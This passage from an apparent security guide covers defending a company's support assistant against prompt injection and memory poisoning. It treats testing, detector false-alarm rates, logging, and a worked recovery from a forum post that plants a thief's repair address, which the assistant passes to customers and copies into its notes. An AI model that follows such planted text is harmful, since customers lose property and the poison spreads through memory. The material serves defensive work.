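Bahmad recommends running a standing set of tests before releasing each new model version or prompt change. Either change can alter how the assistant responds to text from any source, so both require the full set. Adding a tool requires testing its description as well as the forum and ticket comments, because text from those sources may now be able to trigger a new action. A change to the index, such as a different embedding model or shorter passages, mainly requires repeating the retrieval tests.

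If the model's provider lets customers pin a version, the company should do so and move to a new one only after testing it. It should also run a small sample of attacks every day to check for unannounced changes.

If 3 of 300 attacks succeed against the old model and 6 of 300 against the new one, chance could easily explain the increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 1% and 2%, a tester needs about 2,300 independent attempts on each version. A small company can't run that many attempts for every source, but it can still investigate each successful attack as a fault, especially when money is involved.

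### Alerts about rare attacks

A detector that performs well in tests can be almost useless as an alarm if attacks are rare, because nearly all of its alerts may be false. PromptArmor, the best of the four detectors that Dash and colleagues tested on memory attacks, caught 67.67% of the attacks overall and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text. At those rates, if the company ran it on a million items, of which 100 were poisoned, it would catch about 68 of the poisoned items and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

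| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only about one alert in 150 is real. At a minute each, the alerts would occupy one person for more than four working weeks, and she would probably stop reading them carefully long before the end. The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

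where $\pi$ is the share of items that are poisoned, $d$ is the share of poisoned items that the detector catches, and $f$ is the share of harmless items that it flags. Raising $d$ to 100% would hardly help, since the real alerts would still be about 1% of the total. Cutting $f$ to 0.1% would raise them to about 6%.

The assumed rate of poisoning, one item in 10,000, may also be too high. Khodayari and colleagues found injections at roughly a tenth of that rate on the open web, and Nakibly and Babo found far fewer on GitHub. But a company that attackers are targeting could have more.

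False alarms may also be more common in real text than in a benchmark. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari, 2026) contains 12,536 simulated agent runs, labelled step by step to show where an injection enters and which steps it corrupts. In 1,500 of them, the agent resisted an injection, and in another 1,500, legitimate content merely resembled one. The language model that screened the data mistook the lookalikes for injections. One open model generated all the runs, so real lookalikes may differ, but a support forum where customers quote commands and warn each other about scams will contain many.

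The company can get more useful alerts by combining a detector's result with what the assistant does next. A flagged forum post that nobody retrieves can wait, but one that was in the context window when the assistant tried to change an address needs immediate attention. If alerting staff only to cases like the second kept half of the 68 real alerts and one in 500 of the false ones, staff would see 34 real alerts and about 20 false ones. This rule would miss planted facts that only lead to wrong answers, so the company should also check a sample of ordinary answers against its official documents.

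The order of tool calls is another signal. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that look up routing information in memory through a visible tool call. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to look up memory before sending an email, so a monitor can look for that sequence without interpreting any text. The method wouldn't work for the support assistant, because the application loads the customer's notes at the start of each session and no lookup appears in the log.

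### What to record

When someone asks why the assistant gave a customer a particular address, the answer should be in the log. A list of tool calls isn't enough, since it shows what the assistant did but not what it had read. Microsoft wants security teams to have clear records of what changed in memory, when, why and from where, along with attempts to access it, and Copilot's audit events cover part of this. A compact record for one request to the support assistant's model might look like this:

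```json
{
  "request": "r-8812",
  "model": "provider's model name and exact version",
  "system_prompt": "version 41",
  "tool_definitions": "hash of the approved list",
  "context": [
    {"id": "forum-20417, passage 2", "trust": 0},
    {"id": "manual-E4, passage 7", "trust": 2},
    {"id": "note-551", "trust": 1}
  ],
  "tool_calls": [{"name": "get_tickets", "decision": "allowed"}],
  "notes_written": [{"id": "note-602", "trust": 0}]
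}
```

The identifiers let an investigator trace note 602 back to everything the model had read when it wrote the note. She can also find every request that included the forum post. The company has to keep old versions of posts and notes, because an identifier is no help if the author has since edited the text.

The record narrows down which items could have caused the assistant's action but doesn't show which one did. An investigator can test an item by replaying the request without it and seeing whether the action changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) notes that an agent that retrieved ten memories needs ten replays. Each replay also needs repeating because a model's output varies from run to run. The method can miss an attack if two planted notes make the same claim, since removing either one leaves the other in place. *MemAudit* (2026) combines causal attribution with a search for structural anomalies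 in memory. It does this after an incident, when an investigator can accept longer delays than a customer waiting for a reply would.

Detailed logs create a privacy risk. The support assistant's context windows contain home addresses, complaints and sometimes remarks about a customer's health, so a full log is another copy of the company's most sensitive data. More staff may have access to it than to the original notes, and an intruder who steals it gets everything in one place. The log may also preserve a note that a customer has asked the company to delete.

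The company can keep the full text for a short time, perhaps 30 days, in a separate encrypted store that only investigators can open and that logs each access. It can keep the identifiers and links for as long as the notes they describe. But a dormant note may take effect after the full text has been deleted. The investigator would then know which post had produced the note but not exactly what the model had read, unless the forum or the ticketing system still had a copy.

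The logs also contain text that attackers wrote. If the company uses a language model to summarise them for its security staff, the logs become another ingestion surface and need a row in the register.

### Recovering from a poisoned post

Suppose a forum post claims that machines with error E4 should now go to a new repair centre, but the address it gives belongs to a thief. The system indexes the post on 3 March, and on 20 March a customer calls to ask why nobody has confirmed that her machine arrived. The limits on the assistant's actions didn't prevent the theft because the assistant only gave advice.

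The company starts with **containment**, before it fully understands the attack. It disconnects the forum from the assistant's search, stops the assistant from saving new notes, and sends all questions about repair addresses to staff. To preserve evidence, it also turns off automatic log deletion and copies the current index and memory. Customers can still ask how to descale a machine. If the attack had been able to reach a password or an access key, the company would also have to replace it.

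**Tracing** starts with the customer's conversation and leads back to the post. The investigator then looks for everything that came from the post. The search had returned the post in 140 conversations, and the assistant had saved notes after 52 of them. Two of those customers had come back, and the assistant had written three more notes based on the old ones. An employee had also saved a weekly forum digest in the folder of help articles. Searching for the thief's street name would find some of these items, but not a note that says only that the customer should use "the new centre".

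Yang and colleagues compared snapshots of memory from before and after the attack to identify the entries that first contained the hostile text. The poisoned entries that the agent retrieved in later sessions often included some it had written after the attack. With the rewritten text, this happened in 37% to 63% of the later sessions in which the agent retrieved poisoned entries, depending on the memory system. Deleting only the original entries would have left these later ones in use.

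**Removal** has to cover the post, its passages in the index, the digest and every affected note. Staff must delete the post first, or the next indexing run will restore its passages. They can quarantine the 55 notes and read them before deleting any, since many contain only the customer's contact preferences. Microsoft 365's search and removal tools would help with any notes stored there, but not with copies at an outside supplier. The company also has to contact all 140 customers and try to stop any parcels on their way to the thief.

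**Restoration** requires a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the index and memory from an earlier date. The copy must date from before the poison entered on 3 March, not just before somebody noticed it on 20 March. But restoring the whole memory to 2 March would erase more than two weeks of genuine notes for every customer. It is better to restore only the affected customers' notes and rebuild the missing ones from those customers' own messages, in a context window that contains nothing from the forum. Once the index's sources are clean, the company can rebuild the index from them.

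Re-testing should include the original post and variations of it, because a filter that blocks only one street name would pass a test that used only that name. The tester plants these posts in the copy of the system, follows a test customer through several sessions, and checks that the assistant still gives the correct address to people who ask for it. The tester then adds the attack to the standing set of tests.

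Microsoft's account describes the records an investigation needs but not who should do these jobs. The espresso company could sensibly divide them among the owners named in the register.

| Step | Who leads it | When it is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | The security lead on duty, who may disconnect any source without asking its owner | The assistant can't read the suspect source or save notes |
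| Trace | The lead developer, with a security analyst | The list includes every note, document and conversation that the post could have affected |
| Remove | The community manager for the post, the head of documentation for the digest, the lead developer for the notes | Nothing on the list is still in use |
| Help customers | The head of support, with the person responsible for data protection if private data leaked | Every affected customer has heard from the company |
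| Restore | The lead developer | The index and notes match sources that someone has checked |
| Re-test | A tester who didn't build the repair | The attacks fail and ordinary questions still get correct answers |

The lead developer has three of these jobs and may have built the faulty control, so someone else should check the list of affected notes. The company should agree in advance what it expects from suppliers, because only the ticketing supplier can delete a poisoned comment from its backups, and only the model's provider can say whether an old version will remain available for replays.

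The company can rehearse all this on the test system with a harmless false address. The time the team takes to find every note derived from that address helps show whether its logs are good enough. If the team misses a note, the rehearsal should show which link was missing from the logs, and the lead developer can add it before a real attack.
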